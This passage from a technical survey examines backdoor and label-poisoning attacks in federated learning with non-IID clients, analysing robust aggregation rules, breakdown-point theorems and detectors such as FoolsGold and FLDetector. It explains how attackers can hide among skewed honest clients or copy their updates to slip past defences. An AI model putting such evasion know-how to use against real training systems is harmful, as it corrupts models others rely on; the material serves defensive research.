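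The server would do no better against a different attack. The three honest updates are equally long and add up to zero, so any fourth update has an average cosine of exactly 0 with them, and at least one honest client always scores −1/3 or lower. Length doesn't expose the malicious update either, because it is shorter than the honest ones (0.18 versus 0.58). If the server simply averages all four updates, the honest ones cancel and the shared biases move in the attacker's direction.

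### The same attacker among IID clients

Suppose instead that each honest client has a random sample of all six classes. Its expected share of every class is 1/6, so its expected bias update is zero and only sampling noise remains. With $n$ images, the typical length of the noise is $\sqrt{5/(6n)}$, which is 0.014 for 4,050 images. The malicious update is 13 times as long, so it is easy to spot. The attacker could keep it shorter than the noise only by relabelling less than about 1.6% of the data.

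The cosine doesn't help here either, because noise points in a random direction. Honest clients' bias updates therefore have an average cosine of about 0 with each other and with the malicious update. *Secure-CHG* (2026) describes a similar problem late in training, when the average of all updates is close to zero and mostly noise. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) measured this in one run, where the honest clients' mean score for similarity to the average update fell from 72.1 in rounds 1–5 to 28.0 in rounds 16–20. Over the same period, the score of a client that sent pure noise rose from 6.1 to 48.8, because its own update was part of the average and made up a growing share of it.

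### What the example leaves out

The biases are only six numbers in a network with thousands or millions of parameters. The weights of the last layer matter more, and their gradient also depends on the features $h(x)$. For class $c$, the gradient is the average of $(p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[y=c])\,h(x)$, as *OvA-LP* (2025) notes. How much the features change the cosines depends on how much they differ between classes.

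If all images have nearly the same features, the weight gradient is roughly the bias gradient times the average features. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) uses this approximation, which leaves the cosines unchanged. If each class instead activates only its own feature, the cosine between two honest clients with different classes rises from −0.5 to 0. The malicious client has cosines of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.53 with the honest clients, so it still looks like the most typical client. Among IID clients with 4,050 images each, the honest cosines are about 0.999 and the malicious client's is 0.97. Similarity exposes the attacker in this case only because the honest clients' updates are so close to each other.

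The example also has no trigger. The gradient of a bias doesn't depend on what the image shows, so the malicious client only makes "street" more likely for every image. A real backdoor links "street" to a particular feature, such as a yellow square. That link changes weights that honest clients may have little reason to change, which gives a defence more evidence than the biases do. But a real attacker can also shape the update to avoid detection, which the client in the example doesn't try to do.

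Finally, the predictions are equal only at the start. Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, estimate the expected bias update later in training as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_i] = \eta R\Big(q_i \sum_c \mathcal{E}_c - \mathcal{E}_i\Big),$$

where $R$ is the number of passes over the client's data and $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $i$ on images of other classes. If this error is the same for all $C$ classes, the expression becomes $\eta R C \mathcal{E}\,(q_i - 1/C)$. As the model improves, $\mathcal{E}$ falls and the updates get shorter, but they keep their direction. On this approximation, the honest clients' cosines would stay at −0.5 throughout training.

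### Client drift

When a client takes many local steps, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the client's model moves towards one that fits its own data. Researchers call this client drift.

For example, suppose that the buildings-and-street client adjusts only the scene model's biases, in steps of size 1. The model initially gives the client's two classes a combined probability of 33%. After ten steps it gives them 86%, and would probably classify any forest image as a building or a street. If the server averages the models of all three honest clients, their changes cancel. But if the glacier-and-sea client misses the round, the averaged model gives glaciers and sea a combined probability of about 13%, when it should be 33%. With one local step instead of ten, the figure would be 28%.

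Real clients often take more than ten steps. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 20 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of $\alpha = 0.5$. One pass over a client's data took between 7 and 165 steps, with an average of 62. They also tested a way of combining updates that guarantees, to a first approximation, that no client's loss rises. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee held for the updates clients sent, but not for their true gradients. A theorem about gradients therefore may not apply to the updates a server receives.

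SCAFFOLD, an algorithm from 2020, tries to correct the drift. At each local step a client uses

$$\nabla F_i(w) - c_i + c$$

instead of its plain gradient, where $c_i$ is an estimate of its own gradient on the shared model and $c$ is the average of these estimates over all clients. In the scene example with three honest clients, exact estimates would reduce every bias update to zero. Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, worked out how far the correction helps. For convex losses and exact gradients, the error after $R$ rounds of $K$ local steps is at most of order

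$$\left(\frac{L}{K} + \delta\right)\frac{D_0^2}{R},$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the clients' losses curve, $\delta$ measures how much that curvature differs between clients, and $D_0$ is the initial distance from the best model. More local steps reduce the first term but not $\delta$, so beyond about $L/\delta$ steps they bring little benefit. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this is at best a rough guide for them.

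### Why the last layer changes most

Label skew affects the last layer directly, because the label appears in its gradient. If a client has no forest images, every image it trains on lowers the score for "forest", until the model's probability for that class is close to zero. Earlier layers extract edges, colours and textures, which help with many classes, so clients with different classes can still send similar updates for those layers.

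Experiments support this. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, trained a network with CIFAR-10 images at $\alpha = 0.1$ and at $\alpha = 100$, which is practically IID. They measured the disagreement in each layer with what they call drift diversity:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \|m_i\|^2}{\left\|\sum_i m_i\right\|^2},$$

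where $m_i$ is client $i$'s update. It equals $1/N$ if $N$ clients send the same update, 1 if their updates are at right angles, and infinity if they cancel, as the honest bias updates do in the scene example. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it was highest in the final classification layers, while the early layers behaved much as they did with IID data. Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsov (2025), in *PLayer-FL*, found the same pattern on four datasets. They gave every client the same initial model and compared how the resulting models represented the same inputs. After a single pass over the data, the early layers were still similar and the later ones had clearly diverged.

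*From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) found that under label skew, the similarity between two clients' last layers is strongly associated with the overlap in their classes. A defence that examines only the last layer, on the grounds that false labels affect it most, therefore relies on the layer where honest clients also differ most.

The damage from averaging also seems concentrated there. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) examined a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients at $\alpha = 0.05$. The model classified 43% of images correctly overall but none of the cats or deer. The researchers then searched for a small part of the network, a circuit, that could recognise each class by itself. The circuits for cats and deer scored 100%, but each was scored only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every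 image "deer" would also score 100% for deer. Their other test is more convincing, because retraining only the last layer on 200 balanced images recovered part of the lost accuracy.

### Small clients and noisy images

A client with few images sends a noisier update, even if its data come from the same distribution as everyone else's. In the IID scene example, the noise in the biases has a typical length of 0.12 for a client with 60 images. The malicious update, at 0.18, is only one and a half times as long. A client with few images also takes fewer steps per pass over its data, so its update tends to be shorter.

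A client with few images may overfit to their peculiarities if it makes several passes over them. Ye and colleagues blame overfitting for the inconsistent outputs of small honest clients' models in their quantity-skew experiments. Small malicious clients caused a different problem because their updates contained less of the backdoor and so looked more like honest ones.

Mild noise in the images has much less effect. On Ye and colleagues' Gaussian-noise split, the defences performed almost as they had with IID data. The noise doesn't change the class shares, so it doesn't change the bias gradients at the start of training. It does change the features of each image, but because the noise has a mean of zero, most of these changes average out over many images. The remaining effect grows with the variance of the noise, which is at most 0.01 in this split.

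Feature skew tied to image content may not average out. If one client's buildings are all glass towers and another's are farmhouses, the average gradient for "building" differs between them, and $\epsilon_k$ in the first formula no longer shrinks with more data.

### How far honest updates spread

The most direct measurement comes from Chen and Vikalo's 2023 paper. They created 250 clients with label mixes ranging from a single class to perfect balance. In each of 500 rounds, they compared every client's gradient with the gradient on all the data. For CIFAR-10, two curves enclose 95% of the squared distances, after scaling by the learning rate. These curves are at about 0.05 and 0.06 for a client with balanced classes, and at about 0.20 and 0.36 for a client with one class, so severe label skew made the squared distance roughly four to six times as large.

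Gwardys and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 among five clients with two classes each and no class in common, which is close to the scene example. Of their three main set-ups, this one had by far the most conflict between clients' updates, which pointed in partly opposite directions. The set-ups differ in other ways, such as the number of clients, but conflict also grew when the researchers lowered only $\alpha$. However, more conflict did not simply mean lower accuracy, since removing it from the five-client split brought no detectable gain.

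Clients also come to process images differently. In the study of circuits, two clients' circuits for the same class overlapped by about 80% with IID data and 45% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Each client's own circuits overlapped by 85–92% from round to round, so most of the difference between clients was not training noise.

A defence depends on how the spread of honest updates compares with the attacker's distance from them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, plotted honest and malicious updates for a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 and found that label skew made the honest ones spread out towards the malicious ones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) measures the separation for two attacks, using a ratio that is higher when malicious updates stand apart more clearly. For one attack, the ratio fell from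 about 7.0 at $\alpha = 1$ to 4.0 at $\alpha = 0.3$. For the other, it fell from 9.2 at $\alpha = 1$ to 2.9 at $\alpha = 0.5$, then rose to 5.1 at $\alpha = 0.3$. So more skew does not always make an attack harder to detect, perhaps because some attackers adapt their updates to the honest spread.

Even mild skew can hide an attacker. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) tests a defence for drones that learn to recognise fake GPS signals. With IID data, the defence flagged the compromised clients every time. Fake signals made up 40% of the data overall. When their share varied between clients from 19% to 59%, the defence flagged compromised clients 8% of the time, and when it varied from 12% to 72%, the defence never flagged them. The defence scores each client by dividing its deviation by the typical deviation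 among all clients. Skew made honest clients deviate more, so the same backdoor produced a much lower score.

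## Robust averaging and its limits when honest clients differ

A single Byzantine client can move a plain average arbitrarily far by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation rules limit that influence. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), an early analysis of such rules, assumed that all clients' data came from one distribution. When honest clients hold different data, several well-known rules discard much of what those clients contribute, even if there is no attacker.

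### Four rules

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates of $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine. Krum returns one client's update, the one closest to its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $x_i$. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter $k$ separately:

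$$[\mathrm{CM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k\big).$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v - x_i\| .$$

The distances here are not squared. With squared distances, the formula would give the plain mean.

Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ of the average, for example the previous round's result. It then averages the differences from $v$, after shortening any that are longer than a radius $\tau$:

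$$\mathrm{CClip}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

### Clients that hold +1 or −1

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a simple example to show how the median, the geometric median and Krum fail. Suppose that, of 21 honest clients, 11 send +1 and 10 send −1. The mean is 1/21, or about 0.05. The median is +1, and so is the geometric median, because the two are the same in one dimension. Krum also returns +1, since each client in the larger group has one more neighbour at distance zero. All three rules return the value sent by a bare majority and give no weight to the other ten clients.

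Centred clipping does better. With $v = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, it clips nothing and returns the mean. From a bad starting guess of $v = 1$, the estimate moves to 0.52 after one step and close to 0.09 after further steps.

In the scene example, with three honest clients and one that relabelled a fifth of its images as "street", replacing the mean with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum can only help the attacker. The honest bias updates cancel, so the plain mean is a quarter of the malicious update and raises the bias for "street" by 0.05 relative to the other classes, in units of the step size. The coordinate-wise median raises it by 0.10. The geometric median raises it by 0.20, because it equals the malicious update, which lies between the honest ones. Krum scores the malicious client and the buildings-and-street client equally, and a common variant that counts one more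 neighbour returns the malicious update.

### Rare classes without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with no Byzantine clients. For the non-IID version, they included 500 times as many images of the most common digit as of the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and cut the list into equal parts, one per client.

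Each digit has about half as many images as the one before, so the three most common digits make up about 87% of the data. With 24 clients, the number in the paper's appendix (the main text gives 20), about 12 hold only the most common digit, six only the second and three only the third. The other seven digits are spread over roughly three clients. On most clients, training on any image lowers the model's score for a rare digit, so the median update lowers it too.

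The coordinate-wise median reached 97.7% accuracy on IID data and 80.4% on non-IID data. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret accuracies below 90% as a sign that the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images had the same class imbalance as the training images, so a model could fail on most digits and still score above 80%. The plain mean and centred clipping both stayed near 98.8%, so the rare digits were learnable.

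The IID runs appear to have used balanced classes. If so, the comparison changes both the class balance and how the data is split across clients. The result is still a reason to be careful about adding a robust rule as a precaution, because the clients that lose influence may be the only ones with data on a rare disease or an uncommon dialect.

### Attackers who copy an honest client

In a second test, the classes were balanced and 5 of 25 clients were malicious. The malicious clients chose one honest client and sent exact copies of its update in every round, so that client counted six times. No filter can separate the copies from the honest original by their content.

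The table gives the accuracy in per cent for both tests. Training was much shorter in the copying test, which explains its lower starting point.

| Rule | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Copying, IID | Copying, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
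| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The attack harms Krum most because Krum selects an update with close neighbours, and the copied update has five neighbours at distance zero. With IID data the attack has almost no effect, since any honest client's update is a fair estimate of the average.

Karimireddy and colleagues let the attackers observe the honest updates and copy the client whose update lies furthest out in the direction where honest clients differ most. Real attackers usually cannot see other clients' updates, but five attackers who train as instructed on the same skewed dataset would have a similar effect.

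Centred clipping's excellent results in this table come from two tests that are not hard for it. If $\tau$ is larger than every client's distance from $v$, the rule is identical to the plain mean, which did equally well without an attacker and slightly better against copying. It is harder to choose a $\tau$ that limits malicious updates without also clipping unusual honest ones. The right value depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server does not know. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed formula for $\tau$ and left automatic tuning as an open problem.

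### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose to average small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule:

1. Put the $n$ updates in random order.
2. Cut the list into buckets of $s$ updates. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Apply Krum, a median or another rule to the bucket averages.

When clients hold +1 or −1 and are grouped into buckets of two, about half the buckets contain one of each value and average to zero. The median of the bucket averages is therefore usually zero, close to the true mean.

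Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the contaminated share can grow by a factor of $s$. If four of 20 clients are malicious, $s = 2$ gives ten buckets. All four attackers land in different buckets in 69% of random draws, so the contaminated share typically doubles from 20% to 40%. With $s = 3$ there are seven buckets, and four contaminated ones would be a majority, so the server cannot safely use buckets of more than two clients.

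Using buckets of two improved the accuracy of every rule that had failed. On non-IID data without an attacker, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6% with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median. Under the copying attack, it rose from 78.9% to 91.2% with the geometric median, but only from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing reduces the differences between inputs only on average. In some rounds the random draw groups similar updates together, and the bucket averages differ as much as the original updates. An attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. They also object that bucketing increases the share of contaminated inputs.

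Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates. If the server in the +1 and −1 example allows for four attackers among its 21 clients, each +1 client's update becomes the average of 11 values of +1 and six of −1, which is 0.29, and each −1 client's update becomes −0.18. The median is then 0.29, compared with 1 before mixing and a true mean of 0.05.

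To compare rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues use a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Let $H$ be the set of $n-f$ honest clients and $\bar{x}_H$ the mean of their updates. A rule $A$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, whatever the other $f$ clients send,

$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2 .$$

The error may therefore be at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which approaches zero as attackers become rarer. But for Krum and both medians, $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 no matter how small the share of attackers is. The proof reuses the +1 and −1 example, with the attackers joining one side to give it a majority.

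Mixing reduces the coefficient to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1),$$

which does shrink with the share of attackers. The constant is large, though. With 20 clients and four attackers, $\kappa' = 2(\kappa+1)$, which is worse than the coefficient without mixing. The formula promises an improvement only when fewer than about one client in nine is malicious.

Mixing worked better in practice than this worst-case formula suggests. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet parameter of $\alpha = 0.1$. They tried five attacks: copying, flipped labels, reversed updates and two subtler ones that estimate the honest mean and send a modified version of it. The table gives each rule's accuracy (%) under the attack that reduced it most. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages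 the rest.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The plain mean reached 98.0% without attackers, 19 percentage points more than even the best combination. The figures are optimistic because each is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server without test data could not determine when to stop. With the geometric median, bucketing did better than mixing against flipped labels, reversed updates and copying, but its accuracy fell to about 40% under one of the subtler attacks.

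Mixing may also fail to protect honest clients with rare data. If no more than $f$ clients hold a rare class and their updates lie far from the rest, the other clients' neighbourhoods can exclude those updates entirely. The rare class then influences only a few of the mixed updates, which a median can still filter out.

### A bound on how much clients differ

Any guarantee for a robust rule needs some limit on how far honest clients differ, because without one, any update could come from an honest client. The simplest assumption is that the gradient dissimilarity $G(w)$ never exceeds a constant $G^2$.

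Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this fails even for fitting a straight line. In their example the model is one number $\theta$, one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is 0. The dissimilarity is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore use a weaker condition, $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \quad \text{for all } w .$$

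The left-hand side is $G(w)$, and $F_H$ is again the honest clients' average error. The constant $B$ allows clients to differ more when the model is far from a solution and the shared gradient is large. The constant $G$ covers the disagreement that remains when the shared gradient is zero. In the two-client example, the shared gradient is $\theta/2$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

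If a model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, all honest gradients can vanish at the same solution, and $G$ may be zero. The model in the scene example, with only six biases, cannot fit every client's data. At the best shared model, each honest client still has a gradient of squared length 1/3, so $G^2$ is at least 1/3.

### The breakdown point

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove a limit for every possible algorithm, not just for particular rules. Suppose that $G > 0$ and that $F_H$ is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. An algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the excess of $F_H$ over its minimum, only if

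$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(n-(2+B^2)f\big)} .$$

The first condition gives the breakdown point. Without the $B$ term it is one half, the usual requirement that honest clients form a majority. Greater differences between clients lower it. The second condition implies that some error remains even below the breakdown point, however long training lasts.

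For 20 clients with four attackers, the factor that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$ grows as follows:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | no guarantee possible |

At $B^2 = 3$ the four attackers are exactly at the breakdown point, although honest clients outnumber them four to one. With only one attacker among the 20 clients, the factor would be 1/15 at the same $B^2$, and the guarantee would hold until $B^2$ reached 18.

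The proof describes two situations that look identical to the server. It divides the clients into three groups:

- The first $f$ clients have the error $\frac{a}{2}\|w - z\|^2$, which is lowest at a point $z$.
- The middle $n - 2f$ clients have the error $\frac{1}{2K}\|w\|^2$, which is lowest at zero but nearly flat when $K$ is large.
- The last $f$ clients have the error $\frac{a}{2}\|w\|^2$, which is lowest at zero and steep.

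Either the last group is malicious and the first is honest, or the reverse. The malicious clients behave exactly as honest clients with those errors would, so the server receives the same updates in both situations and must return the same model. But the best model is zero if the first group is malicious, and lies between zero and $z$ if the last group is. Any model the server returns is therefore wrong in at least one situation, by an amount that grows with $\|z\|^2$.

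The honest clients must satisfy the dissimilarity condition in both situations. In this condition, $B$ limits how much steeper the outer groups can be than the middle one, and $G$ limits how far away $z$ can be. But once $f/n$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, the middle group can be arbitrarily flat and $z$ arbitrarily far away, so the error is unbounded.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed their updates. They combined mixing separately with Krum, each of the two medians and the trimmed mean, and all four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. That would match $B^2 = 2$, but $B$ is hard to estimate for real data, so the experiment confirms the general pattern more than the exact formula.

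### How close existing rules come

The same work gives a guarantee in the other direction. For gradient descent with a rule whose coefficient satisfies $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the squared length of $\nabla F_H$, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,\big(F_H(w_0) - F_H^*\big)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of $F_H$, $w_0$ is the initial model and $F_H^*$ is the lowest possible error. The second term vanishes with more training and the first does not. With the best conceivable coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, the first term becomes $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ and matches the impossibility result up to a constant.

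Known rules have coefficients larger than the theoretical minimum. For 20 clients and four attackers, that minimum is 1/3, which allows any $B^2$ below 3. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove a coefficient of 2.7 for the trimmed mean, which allows $B^2$ up to 0.38, and 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median, which allows only up to 0.14. These are worst-case values, and the rules may do better on ordinary data, but the proofs cover much less heterogeneity than the theoretical limit permits.

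*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi and Peng, 2025) also splits the error into a Byzantine part that never vanishes and an optimisation part that eventually does. Its algorithms reduce the optimisation part about as fast as any method can.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, add the noise that arises when clients compute gradients on small batches. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of this noise, the permanent error is of order

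$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2} .$$

Clients can remove the $\sigma^2$ part by sending momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. Averaging over time cancels noise but not differences in the data, which are the same in every round. Ruan and colleagues prove that the $G^2$ part is unavoidable for rules with a given $\kappa$. Their proof constructs a worst-case rule, however, so a particular rule could do better.

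Their MNIST experiments, with 17 honest clients and no attacker, separate the two effects. With nearly IID data ($\alpha = 10$) and one image per batch, momentum brought the robust rules close to the plain mean. With skewed data ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 64 images per batch, the robust rules stayed clearly behind the plain mean, and momentum made almost no difference.

Guarding against attackers accounts for part of the gap. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Yang and colleagues that any rule able to withstand $f$ attackers among $n$ clients must deviate from the mean even when every client is honest. The squared deviation can be as large as $f/(n-f)$ times the spread of the updates, which is a quarter of the spread for a server that prepares for four attackers among 20 clients.

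### Training error is not backdoor success

All these theorems concern $F_H$, the error on the honest clients' own data, which normally contains no images with the attacker's trigger. A large network can fit that data about as well with a backdoor as without one, as the traffic-sign example showed, so a low $F_H$ does not rule out a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues state that they study overall accuracy and do not address backdoors.

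Strongly convex error functions are an exception, because they have only one best model. If a model's excess error is $\varepsilon$, its squared distance from the best model is at most $2\varepsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the strong convexity constant, so a backdoor can change the model only slightly when $\varepsilon$ is small. The error functions of neural networks are not strongly convex.

The impossibility result shows that an attacker above the breakdown point can make the overall error large. It does not show that backdoors succeed, because a backdoor attacker wants to keep that error small.

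The harm to rare classes may matter more for backdoors than the theorems do. An attacker might want the model to classify green cars as birds. Honest clients with correctly labelled green cars would normally counteract this, but if only one or two clients have such images, a median could give almost no weight to the updates that correct the false label. Detection methods that exclude whole clients carry a similar risk.

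### When the plain mean is more robust

The worst-case theorems allow attackers to send anything. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study weaker attackers, who have false labels but otherwise train as instructed. This limits how far their updates can stray. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance of an honest gradient from the honest mean, $A$ the largest distance of a poisoned gradient from that mean, and $\delta$ the share of poisoned clients. The permanent error is then of order

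$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the plain mean} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

where $\rho$ measures the rule's accuracy, much as $\kappa$ does, and is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ as long as $\delta$ is below a third.

With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero and the robust rule has a lower error than the plain mean. With one class per client, honest gradients can lie as far from the mean as poisoned ones. If $A$ and $\xi$ are equal and a fifth of clients are poisoned, the formulas give an error for the trimmed mean about 2.8 times that of the plain mean, and for centred clipping five times, ignoring constant factors. Peng and colleagues also prove that when $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, no algorithm that treats clients alike can achieve an error of lower order than the plain mean's. The scene example meets this condition, since $A$ is 0.18 and $\xi$ is 0.58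 for the biases.

Experiments with ten clients, one of them poisoned, agreed with the theory. The poisoned client relabelled each class $b$ as $9-b$, or as the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. For a simple classifier on MNIST with IID data, the plain mean was visibly the worst method. On a mild Dirichlet split, the best methods were FABA, which discards the updates furthest from the mean, and LFighter, which clusters gradients and discards the suspicious cluster. With one class per client, the plain mean was the best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In that last setting, every method did worse than training without an attack, and the trimmed mean failed altogether for neural networks. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to training without a server.

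Here too, the measure is overall accuracy, not backdoor success. The result also depends on the attacker not greatly enlarging its update. A client that multiplies its poisoned update by 100 makes $A$ about 100 times as large, and the usual backdoor threat model allows this. The server would then need at least a limit on the length of each update, but it cannot tell from the updates alone which kind of attacker it faces.

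## Detecting malicious clients when honest clients also look unusual

Robust averaging limits how far any one client can move the model. Detection goes further and leaves suspicious clients out of the average altogether. Ye and colleagues break the work of a detector into three steps:

1. Measure something about each client, such as its update or how its model responds to test images.
2. Amplify the difference between honest and malicious clients, for example by comparing each client with all the others.
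3. Decide which clients to exclude.

Non-IID data can interfere with all three steps.

### Choosing a measurement

The simplest option is to measure the whole update, as the defence in *FLAME* (2021) does. The update contains every trace of a backdoor, but also reflects which classes the client holds and how many images it has.

FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), measures only the last layer of a neural network. False labels from malicious clients and label skew among honest clients both have their largest effect there, so restricting the measurement to that layer makes both more prominent.

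*FreqFed* (2023) applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. It keeps only the slow waves, on the theory that they carry most of a network's energy and that a backdoor shifts this energy. The full transform preserves the angles between updates, apart from scaling, so any advantage must come from discarding the fast waves. The method does not remove differences that come from the clients' data.

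*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past. Let $W_i^t$ be client $i$'s update in round $t$ and $G_t$ the shared model. For an honest client that uses gradient descent,

$$W_i^t = W_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(G_t - G_{t-1}),$$

where the matrix $H_i^t$ describes how the client's error function curves. The server does not know $H_i^t$. It estimates one matrix $\hat H^t$ from recent changes in the shared model, uses it to predict every client's update, and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. An honest client's prediction error is therefore

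$$(H_i^t - \hat H^t)(G_t - G_{t-1}).$$

The prediction error for an honest client is small if all clients have similar data and hence similar curvature. If their data differ, an honest client can be consistently hard to predict.

The remaining two detectors examine what a model does. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß et al., 2024) sends each client's model to other clients, who run it on their own data and compare its hidden-layer activity with the shared model's. Secure hardware prevents these validators from copying the models. FLShield also uses validators, but examines the model's output. For each class, it measures how much the client's model reduces the loss compared with the previous shared model. A backdoored model should reduce it less than an honest one.

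Label skew can make an honest model look bad on both measures. In the earlier drift example, ten local steps on the client with only buildings and streets lowered its model's probability for "forest" from 17% to about 3.5%, which would raise its loss on forest images from 1.8 to 3.4. Ye and colleagues point out that such a model tends to assign its own majority class to a validator's images, much as a backdoored model may favour the attacker's target.

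### Amplifying the differences

FLAME and FreqFed compute the cosine distance, one minus the cosine, between every pair of clients. With 25 clients in a round, each client gets a list of 25 distances, and a malicious client's list should differ from the others. Multi-metrics, another of the nine detectors that Ye and colleagues tested, adds up each client's distances instead. The total doesn't show which clients a given client is far from, so an honest client with rare data can have the same total as an attacker that is far from a different set of clients.

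FoolsGold, which treats close similarity as a sign of collusion, works the other way round. Its targets are sybils, several clients that one attacker controls. If $H_i$ is the sum of client $i$'s updates so far, the basic weight is

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

A client with a near-duplicate gets almost no weight. A "pardoning" step reduces the penalty for an honest client that resembles a sybil, and further steps rescale the weights and push them towards 0 or 1.

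In the original experiments, FoolsGold kept the attack success rate below 1% whether honest clients held one class each or a random sample of the whole dataset. But all the sybils mislabelled images of the same class. Ye and colleagues let the attacker take over ordinary clients, each with its own skewed data, so the malicious updates also differed from one another. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when 20% of each malicious client's data was poisoned but succeeded at 40% and 50%, presumably because the extra poisoned data made the malicious updates more alike.

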